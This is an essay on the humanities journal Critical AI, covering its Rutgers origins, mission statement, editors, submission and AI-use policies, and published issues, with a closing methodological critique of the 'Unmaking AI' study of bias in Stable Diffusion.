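# The journal Critical AI: mission, editors, contents and access

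## Where the journal came from and what it says it is for

*Critical AI* is an interdisciplinary academic journal about artificial intelligence (AI), rooted in the humanities. Duke University Press publishes two issues a year and sells them mainly by subscription. The editor is Lauren M. E. Goodlad, a professor of English and comparative literature at Rutgers University in New Jersey. According to Duke University Press's page *Critical AI*, the journal is based at Rutgers's Center for Cultural Analysis and affiliated with the university's Center for Cognitive Science. The first issue came out in autumn 2023, and by mid-2026 the journal was in its fourth volume.

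The journal grew out of Critical AI @ Rutgers, a research and teaching initiative, and the two share a vocabulary. The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s and has covered many technologies since. Most of what is now called AI is machine learning, in which a computer model adjusts the weights in a very large set of statistical calculations until it predicts its data well. A large language model (LLM) learns this way from enormous amounts of text and can then produce language of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Generative AI is the wider class of systems that produce text, images or other media from patterns in data. The initiative's guide for instructors, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), stresses that these systems are probabilistic. They produce plausible output, which may differ each time.

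The journal belongs to the field of critical AI studies, whose scholars examine AI through history, politics, labour, language and culture as well as through its technical workings. In its teaching, the Critical AI @ Rutgers initiative uses the term "critical AI literacies" for the knowledge people need to understand and question these systems, not only to operate them. In nearly everything it has written, including the journal's mission statement, the group contrasts citizens who make decisions about technology with consumers who passively receive it.

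### From a working group to a first issue

Goodlad is a Victorianist who came to Rutgers in 2017. A year later she spoke at a literary conference at the Australian National University in Canberra and found common ground with Katherine Bode, who studies how scholars should prepare literary archives for computational analysis. Rutgers University's *Unboxing Artificial Intelligence*, a successful application to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US federal funder of humanities research, is the best record of what followed. It is undated, but Goodlad evidently wrote it in late 2020.

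An episode from January 2020 helps explain the journal's origins. Goodlad and Bode both spoke at the convention of the Modern Language Association, the main US body for literature scholars, where Microsoft researchers gave a presentation on AI. Both were struck by the misleading claims they heard there about human-level AI. The editor of the association's journal then wrote a column on the session, citing a start-up founder's promise that AI would write better screenplays than people within five years. Goodlad complained that literature scholars were learning about AI from people with something to sell.

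*Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*, a late 2023 interview from the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences, dates the initiative to 2018, but the NEH application describes Goodlad as still assembling the working group around January 2020. The earlier date probably marks the first conversations. By the time of the application, the group had a steering committee that included computer scientists, philosophers, a neuroscientist, an urban planner and a historian of technology. The Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis, where the working group started, now describes it as an established initiative.

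Goodlad and Colin Jager, the Center's director, were also already working with Duke on a new journal about AI, and Bode had agreed to join as an associate editor. The plan predates OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT by roughly two years, which suggests the journal was not a quick response to the chatbot boom.

Public events preceded the journal. The Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science's *Critical AI* page has the programme of an inaugural online series held in February and March 2021. Meredith Whittaker, then co-director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, opened the series with a lecture on AI and social control. Other speakers discussed automated decisions about poor people's jobs and housing, African ethical traditions as a basis for governing AI, and whether data can be objective. Six of the nine invited speakers now sit on the journal's boards.

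The NEH then funded a proposal from Goodlad and Bode for two workshops of eight weekly meetings each. The meetings would alternate between discussions of readings and invited talks, and the workshops would end with a plan for a peer-reviewed special issue. With further support from Rutgers Global, a university programme, the workshops ran from autumn 2021 to spring 2022 under the title "Ethics of Data Curation". Participants read economic sociology and work on the hidden labour behind AI, heard the linguist Emily M. Bender speak on benchmarks, and watched an interview with the makers of an Indigenous art installation.

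The NEH application listed the new Duke journal as one possible venue for the special issue, "Unboxing AI", which Bode and Goodlad would edit together. They later edited the journal's first issue, "Data Worlds", which looks very much like the one they had proposed and shares its interest in data.

In a talk at Lehigh University, Goodlad recalled that people who had questioned her research began asking for her advice once ChatGPT appeared, according to a student newspaper's report, *Taking an Interdisciplinary Look at Generative AI* (Cassone, 2024). She also said the founders had wanted a humanities journal about AI and a dialogue with computer scientists, data scientists and computational linguists. In October 2023, when Critical AI @ Rutgers was promising the first issue "any day now", the initiative held an online symposium on chatbots for educators, writers and citizens. The issue appeared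 that autumn.

The largest grant with a published amount came later. According to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news service, the Mellon Foundation gave $250,000 for Design Justice AI, an institute that Goodlad led at the University of Pretoria in July 2024 with Australian and South African partners. Her profile at the University of California's humanities institute, UCHRI's *Lauren Goodlad*, also lists funding from the National Science Foundation and an NEH grant that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, cancelled in April 2025. The cancelled grant was presumably awarded after the 2021 planning grant, which should have ended by August 2022.

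In *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, a survey from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Leonard (2024) had already noted that scholars across the field argue that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim, yet depend on public excitement about AI to attract grants. Leonard worried about what would happen if the boom ended. The cancelled grant exposed another weakness, since the boom was still going but the government had changed.

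### A namesake from the same press

In June 2023, a few months before the journal's first issue, Duke University Press published "Critical AI: A Field in Formation", a special issue of *American Literature*, a long-running journal of literary scholarship. The publisher's page for that issue, *Critical AI* (2023), lists it as volume 95, number 2, edited by Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee. It is separate from the Rutgers journal, but the two are easy to confuse in a citation because title, publisher and year can all match.

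A note in *Critical AI: A Field in Formation*, the introduction by Raley and Rhee (2023) to their issue, lists the Rutgers initiative among the field's new research groups and, separately, "the forthcoming *Critical AI*" among its journals. Their issue began separately, with a Modern Language Association roundtable in January 2021, and took account of events only up to August 2022, though Raley now sits on the advisory board of *Critical AI*.

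The special issue is still useful for understanding the journal because its editors tried to define the field. For them, "criticality" means working across disciplines and close to "the thing itself", with some practical expertise. Besides a sceptical attitude, a scholar needs technical literacy (how the code and the models work), sociocultural literacy (how AI relates to capital and to those who manage it) and historical literacy (where neural networks, probability and cybernetics came from). Goodlad's teaching fits this description fairly well. Cassone reports that Goodlad has students probe chatbots and image models to find out how they behave, as a researcher would.

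### The mission statement

Duke University Press publishes Critical AI's mission statement on the journal's page. The statement first describes the journal as "rooted in critical methods from the humanities, social sciences, and arts". It then lists ten occupations whose members the journal hopes to work with, including technologists, economists, health professionals, community organisers, legislators and entrepreneurs.

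The order is deliberate, judging by the NEH application. Goodlad argued in it that when AI research claims to be interdisciplinary, technologists have often added a token philosopher or literary critic to supply guardrails for work already in progress. She proposed instead to put humanists' questions at the centre and invite technologists into the discussion, as the journal does.

The mission statement also requires that partners see interdisciplinary research as a tool for "building and implementing accountable technology in the public interest". A journal with that aim cannot be against technology as such, and the application describes its own project as "far from anti-technology". The aim could instead be criticized for assuming that technology can serve the public interest. Leonard faults the National Science Foundation's AI institutes for a similar assumption, because they investigate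 how AI can serve social good but not whether it can. The criticism applies less to the mission statement because it also calls for the public to help evaluate technologies, and those evaluations can be negative.

The journal is explicitly open to ideas from design justice, an approach in which the communities a technology affects help shape it, and from "antiracist, decolonial, and democratic political practices". This wording is weaker than a commitment, and it doesn't require authors to share these politics. But all the politics it names belongs to the academic left, which authors with other views would notice.

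Cases Goodlad has used make it clearer how these words relate to software. On decolonial questions, she told the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences that most of the data behind text and image models comes from North American or European speakers of English and other dominant languages. Writers and artists who came to rely on such models would be using tools that leave out most of the world's cultures. This concern led to an institute in Pretoria on local languages and design. On discrimination, the Rutgers University application cites HireVue, whose software had scored more than a million job-seekers' video interviews on facial movements, tone of voice and mannerisms. Its example for democracy is the driverless car, which companies planned with little input from environmentalists, urban planners or ordinary people before looking to the public to subsidise the infrastructure.

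The journal is meant to be "legible to scholars across disciplines" and to interested people outside universities. Its broadest aim is to encourage informed citizens and a democratic culture in which researchers and developers answer to people beyond their funders and customers.

The word "accountable" most needs explaining, because the mission statement does not specify to whom a developer should account or by what means. Regulation, audit, liability and public ownership would all qualify, and they would lead to very different technologies. The application goes a little further, though it offers a direction for research more than a mechanism for accountability. It argues that "explainable" software would not be enough, because explaining the code is a technical fix for a social problem. It proposes that AI research start from models of social justice, environmental sustainability and intellectual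 flourishing and "design from there".

### What "critical" means

In the 2023 interview with the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences, Goodlad said that "critical" research has enough judgement and discernment to ask relevant questions and pursue them rigorously, and that the word does not necessarily mean "negative or even skeptical". Her examples were questions that AI's enthusiasts tend to skip: what kind of progress a company is promising, who that progress is for, and what problem the company's solution is meant to solve.

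She took a different tone in August 2026 in *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, a University of California Press interview about her essay in another journal. She described "AI" as Big Tech's preferred label for marketing resource-intensive statistical models, and objected to a "perilous concentration of power" among a few technology oligarchs, the most vocal of whom she called outright authoritarians. She said the push to put "AI first and fast" into workplaces and classrooms was "almost always a losing proposition". But she accepted that pattern-finding in well-curated data could help with climate science, radiology and drug development, and that chatbots might have a place in some auditing, or in computer science courses once students have the core skills. She also said nobody should shame people who enjoy using chatbots.

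The two interviews may not be consistent. The best defense of the earlier one is that it defines "critical" as a method and leaves the verdict on AI open. A journal that wants computer scientists to contribute could hardly define the word as hostility to their work. The definition still distinguishes the journal from much other writing about AI, which doesn't address whose goals a system serves.

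Read charitably, the later interview shows Goodlad applying that method and reaching a conclusion. She sorts uses by the quality of the data, the involvement of experts and the state of the learner's skills, which is discernment in a fairly literal sense. She mainly criticizes how decisions are made, with companies deploying first and everyone else adapting. She also held much of this view before 2023, as the NEH application already included complaints about surveillance, private profit and companies treating the public as customers. On this reading there is no contradiction, and I think the difference in tone can be explained without a great change of mind.

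It is less clear how open the journal's inquiry remains. Most of the AI uses Goodlad welcomes are not generative, and Goodlad makes only narrow concessions to chatbots. In a late 2025 essay, *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language*, Goodlad also regretted a "reluctance to engage in critique" among literary scholars, where "critique" is plainly closer to opposition than to neutral discernment. A researcher with a favourable result about chatbots in teaching could reasonably wonder how the journal would receive it. However, Goodlad was speaking as an essayist in 2026, and those opinions are not the journal's policy.

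Sano-Franchini (2026), a writing scholar at West Virginia University, thinks the mild definition is too broad. Her conference paper, *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, examines how people across the field use the word "critical". The paper is not about the journal, but one of the two definitions it discusses comes from Goodlad's introduction to the first issue. She agrees with Goodlad that "critical" needn't be negative. But she objects that if it covers any evaluation or questioning, then checking a chatbot's answer for errors is critical, and so is working out a better prompt. Ordinary users do both without a university course. The writing scholar Stuart Selber called such skills functional literacy.

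Sano-Franchini would go back to critical theory in the sense of the Frankfurt School, the group of German social philosophers around Max Horkheimer. Horkheimer's 1937 account asks the theorist not to take the existing social order as given, to reflect on where the theory itself comes from, and to help change the conditions it describes. Applied to generative AI, this means asking who pushed the technology forward and why, how it fits into flows of capital, and what people assume when they treat its adoption as compulsory. Sano-Franchini finds it hard to see how any position that takes adoption for granted could be critical. (She also argues that the models are not improving, which events have overtaken, but her case about the word doesn't rest on it.)

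The narrower meaning rules out a lot of weak work. It also risks settling by definition what research ought to find out. A careful study showing that a chatbot helped students might not count as critical because its author did not challenge the social order. Sano-Franchini allows that not everyone must use the word her way. The journal's mission statement, with its antiracist and decolonial commitments and its hope of changing how societies make decisions about technology, is closer to her meaning than to the one Goodlad gave Rutgers in 2023.

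## Editors, advisers and rules for authors

In practice, the people who choose and review articles for *Critical AI* decide how broadly to interpret the word "critical". As of August 2026, Duke University Press's journal page lists 65 of them. Goodlad is editor in chief and cofounder, Camille Gagnier of Binghamton University is managing editor, and Pamela Gilbert and Kaushik Tekur are review editors. Alexa Alice Joubin, Marit J. MacArthur, John Modern and Michael Szalay each edit a special series, a themed run of articles that stays open to submissions. There are also 29 associate editors, including Szalay, each with a named subject area, and an international advisory board of 29.

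The Rutgers initiative has its own steering committee, separate from the journal's boards. Critical AI @ Rutgers's *Steering Committee* page shows that five of its members are also associate editors of the journal. Gagnier is both the initiative's project manager and the journal's managing editor. Kelsey Keyes previously held both jobs, according to an earlier version of the committee's page.

### Who sits on the boards

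Duke lists only institutions for most of the advisers, so the table groups them by career. It groups the associate editors by subject area. Some people could reasonably go in a different row.

| Field | Associate editors | Advisers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature, media and information studies | 7 | 9 | Katherine Bode, Safiya Umoja Noble, Rita Raley |
| Computing and mathematics | 5 | 8 | Emily M. Bender, Arvind Narayanan, Abeba Birhane |
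| History and social sciences | 6 | 7 | Jamie Pietruska, Ruha Benjamin |
| Law, policy and human rights | 3 | 3 | Ellen P. Goodman, Frank Pasquale |
| Education, design and outreach | 5 | 0 | Sasha Costanza-Chock |
| Philosophy | 1 | 2 | Alexander Guerrero, Michael P. Lynch |
| Arts | 2 | 0 | Atif Akin, Baden Pailthorpe |

Thirteen of the 58, a little over a fifth, come from computing or mathematics. Goodlad once complained about AI projects that add a token philosopher, and the journal's inclusion of computer scientists is more than token. Its strongest technical field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Bender, Matthew Stone of Rutgers, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and the research engineer Mark Sammons all work in it. Literature scholars probably need this help most.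 In August 2026 Goodlad told University of California Press that few literary critics know NLP or neighbouring fields, which leaves them open to hype.

The boards match the mission statement's list of ten occupations less well. They include plenty of technologists, teachers and lawyers, and an economist, Maximilian Kasy of Oxford. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a consultancy that audits algorithms, could count as the entrepreneur. But Duke lists nobody as a health professional or a legislator, and Hugging Face is the only AI company represented on either board. This is a mild criticism, since academics usually edit journals and a nurse or a state senator might be more useful as an author.

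### The letter to *PMLA*

Goodlad had already named some of these people in a letter to *PMLA*, the Modern Language Association's journal, about the editor's column on the Microsoft session. *PMLA* published the letter in April 2021 with a reply from the editor, Wai Chee Dimock, under the title *AI and the Human* (Goodlad and Dimock 2021). Goodlad asked how literature scholars could learn to judge a specialist's presentation on AI, and pointed out that humanities scholars seldom shaped the debates about making AI ethical or democratic.

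The letter's main example was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethics team. In a paper, Gebru and colleagues had called large language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models reproduce likely language without understanding it. According to Goodlad, Google ordered Gebru to retract the paper and fired her when she asked why. Goodlad suggested that the association invite Gebru next, or failing that Rediet Abebe, Joy Buolamwini, O'Neil or Meredith Whittaker. In reply, Dimock added Benjamin and Shoshana Zuboff.

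Four of those seven are now on the boards. Whittaker is an associate editor, and Buolamwini, O'Neil and Benjamin are advisers. Gebru, Abebe and Zuboff are on neither board. Bender, who wrote the parrots paper with Gebru, is also an associate editor.

The letter helps explain what kind of technologist the journal recruited. Goodlad wanted literature scholars to hear from people who understood the systems and had no product to sell, and most of the people she named were known for documenting the harm those systems do. The computing members of the boards have similar interests. Duke lists Narayanan under privacy, fairness and ethics, and Deborah Raji under bias and algorithmic justice. There is a good case for this choice, because the industry can easily publicise its own view. The drawback is that few of the editors seem to think the technology is mostly going well, and an editor who did might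 catch weak arguments that the others let through. Some of the letter's technical judgements needed that kind of challenge. For example, it described language models producing something like a Wikipedia article as a future possibility, but they have been able to do that for a long time.

### How international the boards are

Eight of the 29 advisers work outside the United States, one each in Australia, Canada, Germany, Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Twenty are listed at American institutions, and Sammons has no listed institution. The adviser in Germany is Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. Milagros Miceli*. Duke gives only the name of her research group, but John Cabot University's *JCU Welcomes Milagros Miceli for a Talk on Ethical AI* places the group and its institute in Germany.

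The associate editors are more concentrated, with twenty-one at American institutions, including seven at Rutgers. Four are at the Australian National University, where Bode works, and one is at Cambridge. Duke lists no institution for the other three.

"International" is therefore accurate for the advisory board, though most of its members are in the United States. The bigger gap is that Marivate is the only person on either board with a listed institution outside North America, Europe and Australia. This is awkward because Goodlad has criticized AI models for learning mostly from North American and European data. People's workplaces don't show where they come from or what they study, and the associate editors include specialists in postcolonial and global perspectives. Still, the journal aims to widen scholarship across national borders but lists no editor or adviser at an institution in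 Asia or Latin America.

### What a name on the list is worth

Several affiliations are out of date or incomplete. Duke lists Whittaker under the AI Now Institute, whose *Meredith Whittaker* page still calls her its chief advisor, but she has also been running the encrypted messaging service Signal. Berliner Festspiele's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026) identifies her as president of the Signal Foundation in June 2026. Duke also lists Raji under AI Now, but Stanford RegLab's *Deb Raji* profile mentions only a past fellowship there. She is now a visiting fellow at Stanford and will join its computer science faculty in autumn 2027.

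Mar Hicks, listed at the Illinois Institute of Technology, now teaches at the University of Virginia, according to Hicks's website. Pasquale has left Brooklyn Law School for Cornell, where eCornell lists him as a professor of law. All four still work in the United States, so the count by country is correct, but the list isn't a reliable source for where someone works.

The list also doesn't show how much work each member does. Some have clearly done a lot. Bode edited the first issue with Goodlad, and Stone edited a two-part special issue with Goodlad in 2024. Rutgers University's English department announced at the time that the first issue included an essay by Christopher Newfield and an interview with Costanza-Chock, but neither is editorial work. Other members may review manuscripts every month or may only have lent their names, and outsiders can't tell because peer review is confidential.

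### From submission to decision

Authors submit through ScholarOne, an online manuscript system. They upload an anonymised Word document with an abstract of 150 to 200 words and three to five keywords, and put a biography of about 50 words in a separate file. The text follows the 18th edition of *The Chicago Manual of Style*, with authors and dates cited in parentheses and a list of works cited at the end.

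Manuscripts can be up to 8,000 words, including footnotes but not the works cited. The journal also welcomes shorter work, such as think pieces of 2,500 to 3,000 words. The special series have slightly different rules. For Joubin's call for papers, *Virtuality, Embodiment, and Meaning-Making in AI Technologies*, authors first submit a 250-word proposal. The call gives the length of think pieces as "usually 4000 words or fewer" in one paragraph and as 1,500 to 3,000 words in the next. A think piece of 2,500 to 3,000 words meets all of these limits.

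Manuscripts then go to peer review. Under Duke University Press's *Ethics and Policies for Journals*, which covers all its journals, the journal's editor makes the final decision, even when guest editors have chosen the articles for a special issue. An editor with a conflict of interest must hand the manuscript to another member of the editorial board. Authors may not send the same manuscript to two journals at once, and they pay no submission or processing fees.

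### What the format favours

*Critical AI* accepts work from any discipline if readers in other fields can follow it. It asks authors to use few specialist terms, define the ones they need, and keep section breaks to a minimum, as humanities essays usually do. It discourages long explanations of how a technology works. Authors should describe the technology briefly and direct readers to a fuller account in *Critical AI* or another peer-reviewed publication.

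These rules suit an essayist developing a single argument, especially one who already reads the journal and can respond to earlier articles. Because "AI" covers so many technologies and is also a marketing term, the journal asks contributors to discuss a particular technology in a particular use. A literary scholar with a general theory of what "AI" does to culture would have to name a specific system and say where it is used.

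Authors from technical fields have more to change. A typical computing paper has numbered sections for related work, method, experiments and results, so specialists can go straight to the section they need. An author writing for *Critical AI* would have to turn much of this material into continuous prose and explain terms that colleagues take for granted. The advice to cite peer-reviewed accounts is harder to follow for recent systems, because companies often describe them only in their own reports, and someone presenting a new method has no earlier account to cite.

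Duke's journals usually won't consider material already published elsewhere if someone other than the author holds the copyright. This could cause further trouble for computer scientists, who often publish first in conference proceedings. Many would need to write a substantially new article rather than a longer version of the old one. Duke also expects authors to keep their data available to other professionals for at least ten years, although it can waive this for confidential or proprietary data.

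Humanities scholars make the opposite adjustment when they write for computer scientists. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025), whose authors include Lauren Tilton and David Mimno, sets out eight claims about generative AI in the numbered sections of a computing-conference paper. It also warns against computer scientists extracting what they want from humanities research. Humanists who want to influence AI research normally have to adopt its conventions, so *Critical AI*'s format can be seen as more than house style, because it has technologists adapt to the humanities instead.

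Leaving out technical detail also carries a risk, because it gives readers less to check. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, the Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning opened its *Call for Contributions* for an October 2026 conference with a warning from the literary scholar Alan Liu. When interdisciplinary work is shallow, Liu wrote, scholars use the other discipline as a source of metaphors and learn little from it. A short sketch of a neural network could easily become such a metaphor. The journal has enough NLP specialists on its boards to catch these mistakes, provided its editors send them the manuscripts.

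### Authors' use of AI

The journal refuses work "substantially written" by generative AI. Authors who use AI at all must say so in a general statement at the start of the article, for instance in an unnumbered note. They must also cite each use in text, images or tables as they would any outside source.

The journal's citation requirement goes beyond Duke's press-wide policy, which requires only the general statement. But the press-wide policy gives more detail on what to disclose. It covers AI used for editing, formatting citations, translation, data analysis and visualisations, and exempts grammar and spelling tools. The journal's rule has no exemption for grammar tools, so a cautious author would mention them too.

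*Critical AI* has looser rules on authors' use of AI than some journals, which may surprise readers who know its editor's opinions. *In the Library with the Lead Pipe*, a journal for librarians, accepts nothing that generative AI has produced or edited, including translations and data analysis. Its *AI Policy* allows AI only for brainstorming and outlining. The Open Library of Humanities, a publisher of humanities journals, has a less strict *AI Policy*, which accepts AI suggestions for clearer or more grammatical phrasing, partly because some disabled authors need such tools, but not an argument or method that AI has generated wholesale.

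A middle position makes sense for a journal about AI, because its authors need to quote chatbots and reproduce generated images to criticize them, which a complete ban would prevent. Citation shows readers which words came from a machine, but it works less well for a chatbot than for a book because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. Authors would therefore do well to keep a full record of the exchange.

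Duke's AI rules are likely to be hardest to apply to computational research. Duke allows AI for data analysis if the author discloses it, but says authors should not use AI to "generate insights" or draw conclusions. Suppose a scholar has a language model sort 10,000 novels by theme and then writes about the pattern. The sorting is data analysis, but it also produces the article's main insight. The sensible reading is that the scholar may use the model's output as evidence but must interpret it without AI. An author planning such a study should still ask Gagnier, who handles questions about manuscripts, before starting.

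Duke's rules for reviewers are looser in one respect. Reviewers may use AI to help write the review, but they must tell the editor, and Duke does not require anyone to tell the author. They must still read the whole manuscript themselves and may not upload it to an AI platform.

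## What the journal has published

By July 2026 *Critical AI* had published six issues. The first had a theme, and the next two together made up one special issue on large language models. The 2025 issues cover a wider range of topics.

| Issue | Date | Theme or example |
|---|---|---|
| Volume 1 | Autumn 2023 | "Data Worlds", edited by Bode and Goodlad |
| 2.1 | April 2024 | Large language models, part one, edited by Goodlad and Stone |
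| 2.2 | October 2024 | Large language models, part two, same editors |
| 3.1 | 2025 | Includes Purnima Mankekar on data and government in India |
| 3.2 | October 2025 | Includes a framework for investigating image generators |
| 4.1 | 2026 | The latest issue in July 2026 |

Volume 1 apparently had only one issue. Goodlad gave the 2024 dates in her interview with University of California Press, but part two may have reached readers late. *Critical AI* announced a "just-published issue" on Mastodon at the end of January 2025 and was still previewing the next issue that March. Critical AI @ Rutgers was promoting issue 4.1 in summer 2026, and issue 4.2 was due that October on the journal's usual timetable.

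### From "Data Worlds" to 2025

"Data Worlds" included most of the kinds of writing the journal still publishes. One of its research articles, *Thick Description for Critical AI* (2023), is about start-up culture, financial technology and the economics of data. It builds on a sociological critique of data capitalism, adding a feminist and queer interest in bodies and the senses. Rutgers University's English department also lists an essay by Newfield calling for "epistemic equality", roughly the idea that technical fields should not outrank others as sources of knowledge. The literary scholars Heather Love and Seth Perlow and the anthropologist France Winddance Twine contributed review essays.

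The journal has also published a manifesto and an interview. The manifesto, by the artist Sam Lavigne, is about "scrapism". Scraping means using software to copy web pages in bulk, which is how AI companies collect much of their training data. Lavigne wants artists and critics to use it for their own purposes. The interview, edited by Kristin Rose, is with Costanza-Chock about design justice and includes questions from several disciplines.

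Goodlad and Stone subtitled their special issue "Beyond Chatbot-K", where K apparently stands for any version number. Goodlad told University of California Press that technology companies mythologise these numbers to make progress look unstoppable. When the issue appeared, she and Stone expected OpenAI to release GPT-5 soon, and she now considers it one of the company's least impressive launches.

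Part one combines essays with think pieces. *Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice*, by Wallace and Peeler, opens with Deep Nostalgia, a product that the genealogy company MyHeritage launched in 2021 with the Israeli firm D-ID. It animates faces in old photographs, so that dead relatives blink, smile and turn their heads. The journal's rules call for this kind of opening, about a particular technology in a particular use. The same issue has a transcribed interview with Bender and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, and a policy proposal, Conrad's *A Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for Education*. Conrad, who is also an associate editor, adapted the title from a 2022 White House document and applied the idea to teachers and students.

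The 2025 issues again covered data and power, with more attention to countries outside the West. According to the journal's Bluesky posts, Mankekar's article in issue 3.1 traces ideas about data in India from colonial and development projects to Aadhaar, the state's biometric identity system. Articles like this partly make up for the journal's having few editors who work outside North America, Europe and Australia.

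Other pieces the journal promoted that autumn are closer to philosophy. The historian Johan Fredrikzon objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". He prefers "epistemological indifference", because he thinks a language model cannot know anything. The political theorist Luke Fernandez revives a distinction between calculation and judgement from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early chatbot in the 1960s. Fernandez argues that people who let machine logic replace judgement lose their grasp of context and their sense of responsibility to others. Jakko Kemper describes how generative AI makes creative work seem effortless while relying on infrastructure that extracts resources from elsewhere.

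*Critical AI* also publishes work by artists, including a piece by the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group (ARRG!), whose members are Eryk Salvaggio, Caroline Sinders and Steph Maj Swanson. The three showed video works at DEF CON 31, a large hacker convention, in Las Vegas in 2023. In computer security, a red team is a group of trusted allies who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, as Salvaggio explains in Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*. The artists' piece applies this idea to culture by misusing image generators creatively.

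### Special series and book reviews

Duke University Press lists four special series: "Virtuality, Embodiment, and Meaning-Making in AI Technologies" (edited by Joubin), "Generative AI and Writing in Higher Ed" (MacArthur), "Generative AI and/as Religion" (Modern), and "AI's Cultures of Value" (Szalay).

Joubin's call for papers has the most specific question, which is how talking to a chatbot differs from engaging with a character in a novel or play. Nobody writes a chatbot's lines in advance the way a novelist writes a character's. Joubin uses "embodiment" to mean both the tangible form of an abstract idea and the physical life of bodies. A puppet would have only the first, and so arguably would a chatbot with a human voice.

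The journal has also reviewed books by people on its own boards. Aarthi Vadde reviewed *AI Snake Oil*, which associate editor Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor, alongside Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, a book more favorable to AI. Nathaniel Myers reviewed *TextGenEd*, a collection on teaching with text generators that advisory board member Annette Vee edited with two colleagues.

This could be a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence of favouritism. Neither Vadde nor Myers is on the boards, and the journal has separate review editors. Duke requires an editor with a conflict to pass the manuscript to a colleague, so Narayanan could not handle the review of his own book, but a review editor could still commission a review of a fellow editor's book. In a small field, banning such reviews would exclude many of the books readers most want to hear about. It would be better to add a sentence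 to the review naming the connection.

The journal's book reviewers often write articles for it too. Nicolas Malevé and Katrina Sluis reviewed James Dobson's *The Birth of Computer Vision*, which covers the field's military funding. They also wrote "The Photographic Pipeline of Machine Vision", which Duke's page offers authors as a model of the journal's format.

### *Unmaking AI* in detail

*Unmaking AI* (Munn, Magee and colleagues, 2025), in issue 3.2, has the clearest method of any of these pieces. It offers a framework for investigating systems that turn written prompts into images by examining the ecosystem around a model, the data that went into it and the output that comes out. Its case study is Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released in 2022.

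An earlier version of the article, *Unmaking AI Imagemaking* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023), appeared as a preprint in July 2023, more than two years before the journal published the final version. Awais Hameed Khan joined as an author between the two versions. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Unmaking AI Workshop* (2024), Khan and Munn helped run a workshop in Brisbane in December 2024 with partners from Microsoft, Google and Canva. The details below come from the preprint.

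To study the ecosystem, the researcher asks who made the model and what they wanted. A university research group in Munich, a German non-profit called LAION and a London company, Stability AI, developed Stable Diffusion. They released the model openly, so anyone with some technical skill can run and change it on a home computer. Users then made numerous versions, many of them for generating anime, pornography or fantasy heroines.

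Munn, Magee and Arora think this openness has a drawback, because Stability AI can distance itself from what people do with the model by presenting it as a tool that belongs to "the people". A firm that keeps its model closed is more obviously responsible for the results. This is the preprint's best argument, because examining the images alone would not have revealed it.

The data lens covers where the training images came from and who chose them. LAION's dataset, LAION-5B, has about five billion pairs of images and captions. Its developers searched a huge archive of web pages for image tags and took the descriptions that accompanied the images. Stable Diffusion first trained on about two billion of these pairs. Later training used only images that had no watermark, were not low-resolution and had a high predicted "aesthetic" score.

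The authors found three problems:

- **Copyright.** The dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves, and LAION said it was not for commercial use. Stability AI used it for a commercial product anyway.
- **Artists' labour.** Oil paintings get some of the highest aesthetic scores, so the model learned from many artists who never agreed to it. Users can imitate an artist's style by putting the name in a prompt. Artists can opt out, but only from future models.
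- **Harmful content.** Journalists had found terrorist executions and non-consensual pornography in the dataset. Filtering is difficult, though. One company banned certain words to stop sexualised images and also blocked medical illustrations of female reproduction.

The authors also think researchers undervalue the work of building datasets. They compare the paper on the LAION-5B dataset, which had 353 citations, with the paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which had 1,695. They are probably right, although one pair of papers can't establish a general pattern.

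For the output lens, the researcher uses the model slowly and repeatedly to find its recurring patterns and where it fails, rather than to get a good picture. Two versions of Stable Diffusion were prompted for images of lawyers and nurses. The lawyers were all men or looked like men, most of them white and middle-aged or older. The newer version added several people of colour but no women. All nine nurses were young, conventionally beautiful women, most of them white.

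### Does the method rest on too few images?

In *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) criticize humanities scholars, themselves included, for typing in a prompt, getting a bad answer and judging the entire system by it. They call this "humanities red teaming". The criticism is of the whole field, but it applies most to the output lens. Because generative AI is probabilistic, a single output is only one sample. Arguments built on particular mistakes also go out of date. Critics once made much of image generators that drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, a problem newer models have fixed.

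*Unmaking AI* partly avoids this problem. It uses several images per prompt and two versions of the model, and it does not claim to prove bias from its own pictures. For stronger evidence it cites Luccioni and colleagues, who analysed more than 96,000 images from three models and found that white people and men were overrepresented.

Still, small samples can mislead, as a rough calculation shows. In the United States, about one nurse in eight is a man. A model that matched this proportion would produce nine women in a row about 30% of the time, so the nine nurses are weak evidence that the model exaggerates the real imbalance. About two American lawyers in five are women. A model that matched that proportion would produce nine men in a row only about 1% of the time. The lawyers are therefore much better evidence than the nurses, though the preprint treats the two cases alike. (Whether a model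 ought to match the present workforce is a separate question, and so is why all the nurses were beautiful.)

The comparison between versions is also weak because the nurse prompts differed. The older model's prompt included "hyper realistic, 4k", while the newer model's was a longer request for professional photography, so differences between the two sets of images could come from the model or the prompt. Since the older version ran on the authors' own machine, they could have cheaply made several hundred images per prompt and then looked closely at the interesting ones, which would have given their humanistic reading a firmer basis.

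Offert and Dhaliwal also object to calling AI a "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. The term comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback. Critics who accept it may assume they can only test inputs and outputs. But researchers can also trace the history of AI models, because each new model builds on earlier designs and often contains parts of earlier models.

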